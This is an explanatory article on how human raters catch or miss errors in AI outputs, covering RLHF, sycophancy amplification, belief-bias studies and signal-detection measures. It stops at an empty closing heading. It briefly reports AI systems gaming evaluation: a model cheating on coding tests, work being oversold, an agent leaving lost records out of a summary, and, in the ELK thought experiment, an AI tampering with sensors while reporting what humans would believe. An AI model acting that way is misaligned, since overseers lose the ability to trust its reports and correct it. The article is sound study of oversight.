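# How human evaluators detect errors in AI outputs that resemble human reasoning

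## What raters do, and what it means for an output to resemble human reasoning

Developers pay people to grade answers while a model is in training, employers have staff review the code and reports that a model drafts, and members of the public decide whether to take a chatbot's advice. A rater is anyone who makes such a judgement, whether for training, for evaluation or for their own use. An error that a rater misses can do harm in any of these settings, but it does more harm in training because the model learns from the rater's judgement. Researchers study which errors raters miss, and in particular whether errors are harder to see when the output resembles human reasoning, for instance by reaching a conclusion the rater already held or by going wrong where people usually do.

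### How human judgements enter training

Much of the work is paid piecework. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses crowd workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing, according to its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. A system card is the report on safety and capabilities that accompanies a model's release. Google has thousands of quality raters for its search and AI results, and OpenAI has its own "AI trainers", as Schwartz noted in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* (2026).

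Other raters are highly qualified professionals. In *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, Gold (2026) profiled Alice Chiao, a physician who once taught emergency medicine at Stanford. She now works through Mercor, which supplies tens of thousands of experts to AI developers. Chiao asks a model questions based on cases she has seen, sometimes phrased as a worried parent would ask them and sometimes in the jargon of an intake form. Mercor's experts grade the replies against a rubric, a set of criteria they draw up with colleagues in their field. When Chiao finds a reply misleading, alarmist or unsafe, she writes a better one.

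Raters' working conditions vary a good deal. Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, an October 2026 report on this labour market, describes a communications specialist whose client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. This is one worker's account, but raters need time to find errors.

A rater may score a single answer, as in Chiao's case, or choose between two answers to the same question. In review, the rater instead looks for faults in a finished piece of work, such as a code change or a research report, before anybody acts on it.

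Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such judgements to adjust a model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which predicts human approval as a numerical score for each answer. Finally, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. Raters don't see most of the answers in this last step because the reward model scores them instead.

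The usual link between raters' choices and the reward model's numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to question x. The probability that a rater prefers y to another answer y′ is then

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

When two outputs have equal scores, each has an even chance of being chosen. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring output about a 73% chance, and a two-point lead about 88%. Training searches for the scores that best explain the raters' choices. The formula has no term for whether an output is true. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes a preference label as a record of comparative judgement, not a direct measurement of quality.

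RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Lambert divides the training after a model's initial exposure to text into instruction fine-tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format; preference fine-tuning, which includes RLHF and largely concerns style; and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks whose answers a program can check. Models also supply some of the judgements. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists reinforcement learning from AI feedback alongside RLHF. Human judgement therefore matters most where no program can check the answer, as with medical advice or the argument of a research paper.

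Raters may also have to judge a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before or with its answer. Opus 4.6 and many other current models can reason through a request at length before they reply. This reasoning gives raters more to check, but also more text that can resemble their own thinking.

### Why systematic mistakes become the model's lessons

Many rating mistakes do no lasting harm. Suppose each rater picks the worse of two answers a fifth of the time, through tiredness or a misclick. Over a thousand comparisons, the better answer wins about 800, and the reward model gives it the higher score. But if the worse answer repeats a misconception that seven in ten raters share, it wins about 700, and collecting more labels only reinforces the wrong ranking.

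Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk draw the same distinction formally. Averaging reduces raters' deviations if they are independent and centre on a stable preference, but deviations that persistently favour one direction remain, even when the raters never influence one another. They hypothesise that stressful working conditions shift what annotators reward, and leave this for others to test, but the point about averaging applies to any shared bias.

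The last step of training can then magnify the lean. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed this effect for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to affirm a user's belief even when the belief is false. Training seeks high reward while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting behaviour. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the push towards reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. If the starting model endorses a user's false belief 30% of the time and corrects it otherwise, and the reward model scores every endorsement one point above every correction, the share of endorsements rises to about 54% at β = 1 and about 76% at β = 2. If the starting model is nearly certain of the facts and endorses the false belief only 1% of the time, the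 share at β = 1 is still under 3%. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration.

A reward model can turn a tendency in raters' choices into a cruder rule than most raters would endorse, so its faults can differ from theirs. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined models of human preference for biases that included excessive agreement, padding and vagueness, and found that the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. In the training data, the answers people chose and the answers they rejected showed these features at different rates, which gave the models a shortcut. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five high-quality reward models and still found biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence. These results show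 what reward models score highly, but not whether a person who looked for the error would find it.

### The problem as the UK AI Security Institute states it

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, treats raters' errors as a separate research problem, which it calls systematic human error. Its *Cognitive Science* agenda starts with a model that produces text, code or actions, and one or more raters who express preferences about them. The model has more expertise on the task than the raters or any AI assistants advising them. Each output still has a quality that is knowable in theory, even if nobody can discern it immediately. In AISI's example, a model writes code for judges who cannot tell, just from reading it, whether or how it will run. Whether the code has faults does not depend on what the judges think, so they can miss an error rather than merely differ in taste.

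Training AI systems to produce good outputs is hardest on what *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people reliably recognise a photograph of a bus, even though nobody can easily specify what makes it one. Deciding what a set of experiments implies about an AI system's safety is also fuzzy, but the paper argues that human approval does not indicate correctness on this task.

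AISI's list of causes includes idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, cognitive biases, flaws in reasoning and moral blind spots. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, adds findings from decades of work on judgement: irrelevant alternatives shift people's choices, anchors skew their numerical estimates, and people stop searching once they find a good enough option. The proposal asserts that these distortions contaminate the feedback used to train production AI systems. It also acknowledges that researchers have rarely applied this literature to the evaluation of open-ended text, so for now the claim is mostly an extrapolation.

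UK AISI's alignment team has suggested a deliberately pessimistic way to model the raters. The team would assume that people are wrong on some unknown fraction ε of the questions they answer, rather than treat human error as unbiased. It then asks whether someone who could choose which questions make up that fraction could flip the final result. If so, the oversight procedure should report that it is uncertain. In this model, where the errors fall matters more than the overall error rate, and resemblance to human reasoning is one possible factor in where they fall.

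### Four kinds of resemblance

"Human-like" can mean several things. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines it by behaviour. A human-like system gives the judgements that people give, and it also shows their patterns of error, their uncertainty and the spread of their answers. The paper distinguishes this from human-level performance, which means matching people's accuracy. A program that solves mathematical problems by methods unlike human thought may be human-level without being human-like. A system can also reach human-like judgements through internal representations that are nothing like a person's. For the study of raters, it helps to specify further which aspect of an output resembles which aspect of human reasoning.

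An output may reach **the same conclusion as the rater**. For example, a homeowner who is sure that the damp in a bedroom wall comes from the roof asks a chatbot, and the chatbot gives the same cause. Matching one person's belief doesn't make the answer right or wrong, and the roof may well be the cause. Shapira and colleagues count a reply as agreement if it endorses the stance in the prompt, whether or not that stance is correct.

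An output may contain **the same mistakes that people make**. If the price of a £100 coat falls by 20% and then rises by 20%, the coat costs £96, though it is tempting to answer £100. A model that answers £100 has made a human-like error, which is a mistake on a case that most people also get wrong, or one of a kind that people commonly make. A non-human error is a mistake on a case that most people get right. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, imagine a model proposing that cabbages eat goats. The comparison is with people in general, so a rater who is good at percentages may not make the model's mistake about the coat.

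Researchers also need to measure what most people get right rather than guess. When Ying and colleagues gave 117 people questions from nine AI benchmarks, they agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time on average. On one task, judging whether a remark was supportive, their agreement fell below chance. Many of the questions were subjective, so the gap reflects doubtful answer keys as well as human error.

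An output can resemble human reasoning by using **the same strategy as the rater**. To work out a 15% tip, one diner might take a tenth of the bill and add half of that amount, while her friend multiplies the bill by 0.15 on a phone. An AI that writes out the first method matches the diner's strategy but not her friend's, although both methods give the same tip. Air traffic control researchers use the term "strategic conformance" for the degree to which a machine's solution and reasoning match those of the individual using it.

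**Human wording or authorship** can vary while everything else stays fixed. A letter about a rent increase may include a manager's name and an apology, or a notice that software wrote it, without any change to the figures. Training on human feedback especially affects wording. Lambert illustrates style with two replies to someone who is panicking about a presentation. Both advise practice and rest, but one is brusque and the other begins by acknowledging the stress. He credits RLHF with the warm and engaging manner that people now expect of chatbots, but this manner doesn't show how the model reached its answer.

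In ordinary use, these likenesses often occur together. If the rater also believes that the coat is back at £100, the model's answer matches the rater's conclusion, a common human mistake, and very likely the rater's method. To find out which likeness leads raters to miss the error, an experimenter has to vary one and hold the others constant.

### What researchers measure

Studies of raters record different responses, and they are easy to confuse:

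- Detection is flagging flawed outputs and passing sound ones, as judged against the ground truth, meaning the correct answer or the known location of an error.
- Agreement is holding the same view as the output, whether or not that view is correct.
- Trust is the expectation that the system will get things right.
- Reliance is acting on an output, and overreliance is acting on it when it is wrong.

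Evidence that people like, believe or follow human-like outputs is only indirect evidence about the errors they would catch. For example, a nurse at the end of a long shift may follow a dosage tool she does not trust, and a reader may agree with every line of a report without checking any of them.

There are two opposed hypotheses about which errors people miss. One is that errors resembling human ones are harder to spot, because people tend to overlook mistakes they would have made themselves. The other is that unfamiliar errors are harder to spot, because people look for the kinds of mistake they already know. Bowkis and colleagues use versions of both to explain why human reviewers could miss errors in AI-written safety research.

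## Why resemblance might hide errors, and why it might expose them

The hypothesis that resemblance hides errors assumes that a rater solves the problem herself and compares answers, in which case she will approve any mistake she also makes. The hypothesis that resemblance exposes errors assumes that she reads through the output for faults, so she has to look in the right place and recognise a fault when she sees it. Much of the case for each hypothesis is argument rather than measurement, and each argument holds only under certain conditions.

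### Raters who solve the problem themselves

Suppose a rater answers a set of two-choice questions without letting the model's answers influence her, and approves each output that matches her own answer. For question i, let aᵢ be the probability that a rater answers correctly, and let mᵢ be 1 if the model's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. When the model is wrong, a rater who answers correctly flags the output. A rater who answers incorrectly approves it, because there is only one wrong option and she and the model both chose it. The probability of catching the error is therefore aᵢ.

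The hit rate is the average of aᵢ over the questions that the model gets wrong:

hit rate = Σ aᵢmᵢ / Σ mᵢ

Dividing top and bottom by the number of questions turns the top into the mean of aᵢmᵢ and the bottom into the model's error rate, m̄. The mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the covariance, a measure of whether two quantities rise and fall together. With ā for the raters' mean accuracy,

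hit rate = (ā m̄ + cov(a, m)) / m̄ = ā + cov(a, m) / m̄

If the model's errors are unrelated to what people find difficult, the covariance is zero and the hit rate equals the raters' own accuracy. If the model errs mainly where people err, the covariance is negative and raters catch fewer errors. If it errs mainly where people are right, raters catch more.

Suppose raters correctly answer 90% of 50 easy questions and 40% of 50 hard ones, so that their mean accuracy is 65%. A model is wrong on 20 of the 100 questions. On average, the results depend on where those 20 errors fall:

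| Where the 20 errors fall | Covariance | Errors caught | Errors approved | Sound answers approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on hard questions | −0.05 | 8 | 12 | 57 | 69 |
| Half on each | 0 | 13 | 7 | 52 | 59 |
| All on easy questions | +0.05 | 18 | 2 | 47 | 49 |

The model is 80% accurate in every row, but the number of answers raters approve ranges from 49 to 69. Correct answers add to the gap, because on hard questions they often contradict the raters, who then flag them as wrong. Raters would approve only 65 answers from a flawless model, fewer than from a model that makes 20 mistakes on the hard questions.

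A flawless model doesn't get the most approvals in this example because raters do worse than chance on the hard questions, as people can when a question invites a particular misconception. If raters were right 60% of the time on those questions, the flawless model would get the most approvals, even though raters would still catch fewer errors there than on the easy questions. With the original 40%, using the majority vote of three independent raters would lower accuracy on the hard questions to 35% and raise it to 97% on the easy ones.

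When a question has more than two options, a rater can be wrong and still flag the model's error, because her wrong answer may differ from the model's. Suppose that 40% of raters choose the right answer to a four-option question and the rest split evenly among the wrong ones. Only 20% then share the model's mistake, and 80% flag it, half of them because they chose a different wrong answer. If every rater who errs makes the model's mistake, 60% approve. For the error to go unnoticed, the rater and the model have to make the same mistake, which is a stronger condition than finding the same question difficult. They can make it for different reasons, since a rater who only compares answers doesn't see how the model reached its answer.

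### Raters who check the steps

A rater who reads the working can catch errors on questions she could not have answered herself. Few people can factor 8,051 in their heads, but anyone with a pencil can check that 83 times 97 equals 8,051. When raters read the working, their hit rate is their average chance of recognising each flaw, which depends on the flaw and how it is presented as well as on the question. If the 20 errors on hard questions were all arithmetic slips that raters spotted 80% of the time, they would catch 16 instead of 8. If each error rested on a step that the raters would have taken themselves, reading the working would help them little.

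Research on syllogisms, arguments that draw a conclusion from two premises, suggests that solving and checking differ psychologically too. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) compared how well people judged a given conclusion with how well people in earlier studies had produced one. Two valid forms were hard in both tasks, but two invalid forms that people judged unusually badly had ranked as the 15th and 22nd easiest of 64 when people had to produce the conclusion. A rater's accuracy at solving problems therefore may not reliably predict her accuracy at checking them.

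### What training on approval leaves behind

Training on human feedback can also change which errors a model makes. It favours outputs that appear correct to human judges, so the errors that remain are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Bowkis and colleagues call this optimisation pressure.

Part of the effect occurs with any filter that catches some errors more often than others. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of 100 obvious errors and 40% of 100 subtle ones. If they discard everything they flag, 10 obvious errors and 60 subtle ones remain, so the subtle share rises from 50% to 86%. The review still improves the work, because the total falls from 200 errors to 70, but the average remaining error is harder to find.

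Training can go beyond filtering and add hidden errors when most raters share a mistake. On one of the hard two-choice questions, 60% of raters prefer the wrong answer, which in the Bradley–Terry model gives that answer a score lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Suppose the model gave the wrong answer 20% of the time before training. In the idealised solution that Shapira and colleagues analysed, training raises that figure to about 27% with a weak push towards reward (β = 1) and to about 65% with a stronger one (β = 5). On an easy question, where 90% of raters prefer the right answer, the same training cuts errors from 20% to about 3% at β = 1.

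The argument therefore depends on raters being systematically wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues apply it only to tasks where they think this happens. They also acknowledge that many errors in current AI research are still fairly easy to catch. Their examples include overselling incomplete work and attempting to cheat on coding tests, which Claude Opus 4.7 did in 45% of cases when the task was impossible. Training has evidently not removed every visible fault. They expect the problem to grow as agents take on work that is harder to verify and reviewers must check more of it in less time. The argument is a prediction about training, which other researchers have tested by training models on human approval.

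### Errors in places where nobody looks

Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI agents to make what they call alien mistakes, which do not resemble human ones and which reviewers may struggle to identify even when they would be easy to correct. In their example, an agent writes a test of whether a model is scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective, and names the file scheming_test.py, which can reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not think to check for it. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model could work out the test's purpose from details that a reviewer would never inspect.

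This seems to conflict with the argument from optimisation pressure. If training leaves the errors that people fail to spot, one might expect those errors to be human-like. But a reviewer can miss an error either by not looking at it or by looking and seeing nothing wrong:

P(catches the error) = P(looks at the right place) × P(recognises the error, having looked)

Suppose that 90% of reviewers read a paper's central argument closely, but only 30% of those readers recognise the statistical fallacy in it, because the rest would have reasoned the same way. Suppose also that only 30% of reviewers look at the file names, but 90% of those who look see the problem. In both cases, 27% of reviewers catch the error. Training on approval depends on this overall rate, so it would favour both errors equally. The two arguments are therefore compatible, since "least likely to catch" covers both familiar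 fallacies and strange oversights. Together they don't establish which group is larger, or whether resemblance makes the average error harder or easier to find.

The argument about alien mistakes also has limits. It is weak for short questions that raters solve themselves, because they will catch an error, whatever its cause, on a question that most people get right. It is stronger for a long report or a body of code, which nobody can check by comparing one answer with another. Even there, the mistake must look ordinary, like a wrong but plausible file name, because a reader would immediately notice something as odd as a cabbage that eats goats.

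The two kinds of oversight probably also call for different remedies. Once somebody discovers the problem with file names, a team can add it to a checklist. A fallacy that the whole team shares is harder to list because nobody yet recognizes it as a fallacy. The checklist will still be out of date if each new model makes new kinds of mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues add a harder case, in which a solution depends on concepts that people cannot follow at all. A reviewer with unlimited time could then look directly at the error and still be unable to judge it.

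### Models that report what a person would believe

A rater may also lack the information she needs. Suppose an AI agent moves a company's customer records to a new database and the rater sees only its closing summary. She has to guess what the agent did, and her approval reflects how good each possibility would be, weighted by how likely she thinks it is. If the agent lost 30 records and left this out of the summary, she can't detect the loss from the summary, however expert she is or however long she studies it.

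Suppose G is the true value of what an agent did and Ĝ is the value the rater assigns. Across many tasks, mean Ĝ minus mean G equals the rater's average overestimation minus her average underestimation. If no agent can maximize both means, an agent that maximizes mean Ĝ has a higher mean Ĝ and a lower mean G than one that maximizes mean G. The rater must therefore overestimate its work more, underestimate it less, or both. Even reducing underestimation can do harm, because an agent could achieve it by spending its time documenting good work instead of doing more of it. Resemblance may matter here because the rater uses experience to fill in what she can't see, so a summary that reads like a careful colleague's may lead her to imagine equally careful work.

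Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe an extreme case of this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. In their thought experiment, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people judge the predicted footage. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The AI's prediction would then depend on the tampering, but the footage would look fine.

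The obvious remedy is to train another part of the system, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply answers for simple cases in which they are confident about what happened, and hope that the reporter will also answer honestly in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues described two reporters that would pass this training. A direct translator translates the predictor's representation of the vault into human terms. A human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions. The two give the same answers when people judge correctly, but different answers when the footage misleads people.

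If people make even one mistake in the training answers, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces the mistake. Such a model would make the same errors people make. In the earlier example, a model that always gave the answer most raters would give would be right on the 50 easy questions and wrong on the 50 hard ones. It would get 75 approvals with 50% accuracy, while a flawless model would get 65.

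Christiano and colleagues described this as a possible failure that a reliable training method must rule out. They did not predict it, and they thought it was unclear which reporter ordinary training would find. They were also fairly hopeful about handling mistakes in the labels. Developers could penalise an answer only when people are confident that an alternative is better, or train an AI critic to point out possible errors in human judgements. They could also look for methods that learn from less data. If learning the honest reporter takes 10,000 examples, training can tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000.

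Even with perfect labels, the two reporters would tie, and the proposed tie-breakers have had problems. One family of proposals rewards a reporter whose answers change with the predictor's internal state, on the assumption that a human simulator would mostly ignore that state. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. The reporter can use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider consistent with the footage. Its answers then vary as required but still contain only what the person could have believed.

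### How people check conclusions they already accept

Long before chatbots existed, psychologists studied whether people catch errors in arguments they agree with. In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) asked students whether conclusions followed from short passages. For example, if no cigarettes are cheap and some addictive things are cheap, it follows that some addictive things are not cigarettes. If no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are, the same conclusion does not follow, because every addictive thing could be an expensive cigarette. The conclusion is believable both times, so a reader has to examine the premises to notice the difference.

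The researchers knew which arguments were valid, so their results measure detection. With a rejected invalid argument counted as a hit and a rejected valid one as a false alarm, they were as follows:

| Experiment | Conclusion | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 students) | Believable | 8% | 8% |
| 1 | Unbelievable | 92% | 54% |
| 2 (64 students) | Believable | 34% | 14% |
| 2 | Unbelievable | 87% | 38% |
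| 3 (32 students) | Believable | 33% | 9% |
| 3 | Unbelievable | 94% | 47% |

This tendency to accept believable conclusions whatever the logic is called belief bias. It persisted in the third experiment, where the instructions put extra stress on accepting only what follows from the passage. One explanation Evans and colleagues considered is selective scrutiny, in which people accept a conclusion they agree with and check the logic mainly when they disagree. Another is that people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow, so they accept one that the premises merely allow.

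Selective scrutiny would make reading the steps less effective for catching errors. A rater who reached the same wrong answer as the model would approve it before getting to the faulty step, so she would do no better than a rater who only compares answers.

Later work casts doubt on this account. Trippas and colleagues pooled 22 studies with 993 participants and measured people's ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones separately from their general readiness to call an argument valid. On their scale, where zero means no ability to tell the two apart, people scored 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones, and the ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost completely. Believability made people accept more arguments, both valid and invalid, but did not make them reliably worse at telling the two apart. This is an average, and some of the data suggest that the effect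 of belief varies with a person's reasoning ability.

At least two explanations for the extra acceptances remain. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019) contrast a response bias, in which people apply a more lenient standard to believable arguments, with an effect on reasoning, in which believable arguments seem stronger. Asking raters to be stricter with answers they like is a more natural remedy for a lenient standard than for an argument that seems strong. Under either explanation, raters approve more errors when the conclusion is agreeable, and a reward model is trained on those approvals.

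The format of the task may matter too. *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014) reports two experiments in which participants saw two arguments side by side and had to choose the valid one. Neither found evidence of belief bias. This is mildly encouraging because RLHF raters often compare pairs of answers too, but unlike the participants, they have no guarantee that either answer is sound.

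These puzzles also differ from the review of AI outputs in that their believable conclusions were true and only the arguments for them were bad. A rater whose beliefs are mostly accurate is right to spend her time on answers that surprise her. This habit does the most harm when she holds a false belief and the model's answer agrees with it.

Raters might be more careful with a familiar argument if it came from somebody else. To test this, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues asked 237 people to solve five logic problems and justify their answers (*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, 2015). The participants then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and an argument that supposedly came from another participant. On one problem, the researchers presented each participant's own answer and argument as someone else's, and a different answer as the participant's own.

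About half the participants later said that they had noticed, and the researchers excluded them from the main analysis. Of the others, 56% rejected their own argument. They rejected it more often when their original answer was invalid (66%) than when it was valid (41%), so they could partly tell the two apart. A second experiment with 174 people gave similar figures, 69% and 43%. In that experiment, the researchers also asked people to justify a quick first answer before any switch took place. Only 23 of 164 changed their answer at that point, and they were about as likely to abandon a valid answer as an invalid one.

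This suggests that someone who rates AI outputs can still properly scrutinize an argument identical to her own when it comes from elsewhere. But the participants also believed they had given a different answer, and that disagreement may have prompted their scrutiny. If so, a rater who agrees with the model would not scrutinize its argument any more closely than her own. The result is also harder to interpret because people who had solved the problem correctly were more likely to notice the switch and so be excluded. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a news article about the study, raised the possibility that some of those who remained were not paying much attention.

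A participant in this design could reject an argument without finding a flaw in it, simply by keeping the answer she thought was hers. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* used the same trick with estimates of life expectancy in different countries. People gave more weight to an arbitrary estimate that the researchers attributed to them than to their own earlier estimate presented as advice. Attachment to an answer they believed was theirs may therefore explain some of the rejections that Trouche and colleagues observed, but it does not readily explain why people rejected invalid arguments more often than valid ones.

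The source of an argument may matter less than one would expect. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe an experiment in which participants seemed to evaluate equally strong arguments the same way whether they were attributed to highly trusted or highly distrusted sources. They predict that a speaker's standing affects how hard people try to understand an argument, but not what they conclude for a given amount of effort. If the same is true of AI outputs, a human-sounding style would affect error detection mainly by changing how closely raters read.

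## How error detection is measured

To measure detection, researchers need outputs with known flaws and a record of which ones raters flagged. Every judgement then has one of four outcomes:

| | Rater flags it | Rater approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed output | Hit | Miss |
| Sound output | False alarm | Correct approval |

The hit rate is the share of flawed outputs that raters flag, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that they flag. The hit rate alone doesn't measure how well raters tell flawed outputs from sound ones, because a rater who flags every output catches every error.

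Overall accuracy can also mislead when most outputs are flawed. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), 125 undergraduates each checked ten worked solutions to school maths problems, nine of which contained a planted error. Those who read the solutions as ordinary text judged 73.5% of them correctly, but would have scored 90% by marking every solution wrong.

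The names of these rates vary between papers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) defines the "human false positive rate" as how often people judge a wrong output to be correct, which is the miss rate. Elsewhere, "false positive" usually means a false alarm, where people judge a correct output to be wrong.

### Sensitivity and willingness to flag

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) reports both rates for experts who checked an AI judge of teaching videos. The judge, also called EduPanel, scores each video from 1 to 5 on ten criteria, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve experts with teaching experience first scored 12 videos on their own. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, and rated their agreement with each score from 1 to 5. The researchers had replaced some of the scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the originals.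 They counted an error as caught when an expert rated their agreement with the wrong score 1 or 2.

The analysis covered 26 planted errors and 80 scores that the researchers counted as correct. With 12 experts, that makes 312 judgements of planted errors and 960 of correct scores. The published rates imply roughly these counts:

| | Flagged | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted error | 137 (44%) | 175 (56%) | 312 |
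| Correct score | 96 (10%) | 864 (90%) | 960 |

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who oversee AI. The theory assumes that each output arouses some amount of suspicion and that the rater flags it if her suspicion passes a threshold. Flawed outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but some sound outputs arouse more than some flawed ones. The theory therefore separates two reasons for a low hit rate: the rater can barely tell flawed outputs from sound ones, or she sets her threshold high.

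Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' average suspicion, in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages. With H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate,

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the mean of the normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.84) ≈ 1 and z(0.16) ≈ −1. A rater who cannot tell flawed outputs from sound ones has a d′ of 0. A positive c means the rater is reluctant to flag outputs as flawed.

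For the EduPanel experts, z(0.44) ≈ −0.15 and z(0.10) ≈ −1.28, so d′ ≈ 1.13 and c ≈ 0.72. They had some ability to tell wrong scores from right ones but were reluctant to flag scores as wrong. A group with the same ability (d′) and a neutral threshold (c = 0) would catch 71% of the errors instead of 44%, and would wrongly flag 29% of the correct scores instead of 10%.

An output that reads like human reasoning could lower the hit rate in two ways. It could make errors harder to distinguish, which lowers d′, or it could make raters more lenient, which raises c and reduces false alarms along with hits. The same analysis can show whether an intervention changed d′ or c. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that training analysts to recognise AI-generated images raised d′ by 0.36, with no statistically significant change in c. The analysts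 had become better at telling the images apart, rather than just calling more of them fake.

Both formulas assume that suspicion varies as much among flawed outputs as among sound ones. If it doesn't, a change of threshold alone can alter d′. For example, in the second syllogism experiment by Evans and colleagues, the formula gives a d′ of 0.67 for believable conclusions and 1.43 for unbelievable ones, but the larger analysis by Trippas and colleagues found almost no difference between the two. A single pair of rates can't show how much of the gap between 0.67 and 1.43 comes from the assumption.

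*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) explains that each level in a set of confidence ratings can serve as a threshold with its own hit and false alarm rates. Plotting these pairs of rates traces the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, and the area under it, the AUC, measures sensitivity without assuming any particular distribution. The AUC is the chance that an evaluator rates a randomly chosen flawed output as more suspect than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The EduPanel experts' AUC was 0.77, close to the 0.79 that a d′ of 1.13 would imply under the equal-spread assumption.

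A study also needs enough error-free outputs. The function z is infinite at 0 and 1, so d′ can't be calculated for a rater with no false alarms. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of false alarms and 1 to the number of trials. In the school maths experiment, each student saw only one error-free solution, so this correction would put a student's false alarm rate at either 25% or 75%. Pooling the students' responses gives a usable average but little information about any one student.

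### What counts as noticing an error

A yes/no verdict is the simplest response to collect, but a rater can flag a flawed output for the wrong reason, such as distrusting a sound step while missing the real mistake. Asking her to name the faulty step guards against this. Among the students who read ordinary text in the school maths experiment, accuracy was 73.5% for the verdict and 66.1% for finding the faulty step.

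In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) first asked raters to choose the step containing the error, "no error" or "I cannot determine". They then asked what kind of error it was, including some wrong options to identify raters who had only a vague suspicion. The solutions averaged about four steps, so a rater who merely sensed that something was wrong could still guess the right step about a quarter of the time. Asking raters to locate errors also works less well for omissions, such as a missing warning in a reply to a patient, because there is no faulty sentence to point to.

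Confidence ratings carry more information than verdicts, but researchers have to decide how to treat the middle of the scale. In EduPanel, a rating of 3 out of 5 didn't count as catching the error. Wen and colleagues asked raters how confident they were that an output was correct, in steps of 25%, and counted anything above 50% as approval. An undecided rater therefore counted as missing the error in EduPanel but as rejecting the output in Wen and colleagues' study, so the two studies' hit rates aren't directly comparable.

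Incentives can also distort confidence ratings. Wen and colleagues paid evaluators who judged a program with full confidence $9 if they were right and $1 if they were wrong. At 75% confidence, the payments were $4 and $2, and an undecided answer earned $2. An evaluator with an even chance of being right would therefore earn an average of $5 by claiming certainty and $3 by claiming 75% confidence. Full confidence always paid best on average, and Wen and colleagues caution against reading the ratings as true probabilities.

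Other studies infer detection from what people do with an output. In one experiment, physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted replies to patients, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026).

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes an error as missed when a physician did not revise the AI-generated draft to address it. This measure would not distinguish a physician who noticed a mistake, judged it harmless and sent the draft anyway from one who never saw it.

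EduPanel recorded whether experts agreed with the AI's output and whether they revised their own scores, and the two measures gave different results. Experts revised their scores in 21% of instances with planted errors and 17% with correct outputs. Counting revisions as detections would give a d′ of about 0.15, compared with 1.13 for agreement. But the experts had already scored each video themselves, so one who noticed a wrong AI score had good reason to keep her own. Revision was therefore a poor measure of error detection in this design, and the low d′ doesn't show that experts ignored errors they had noticed.

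### Planted and natural errors

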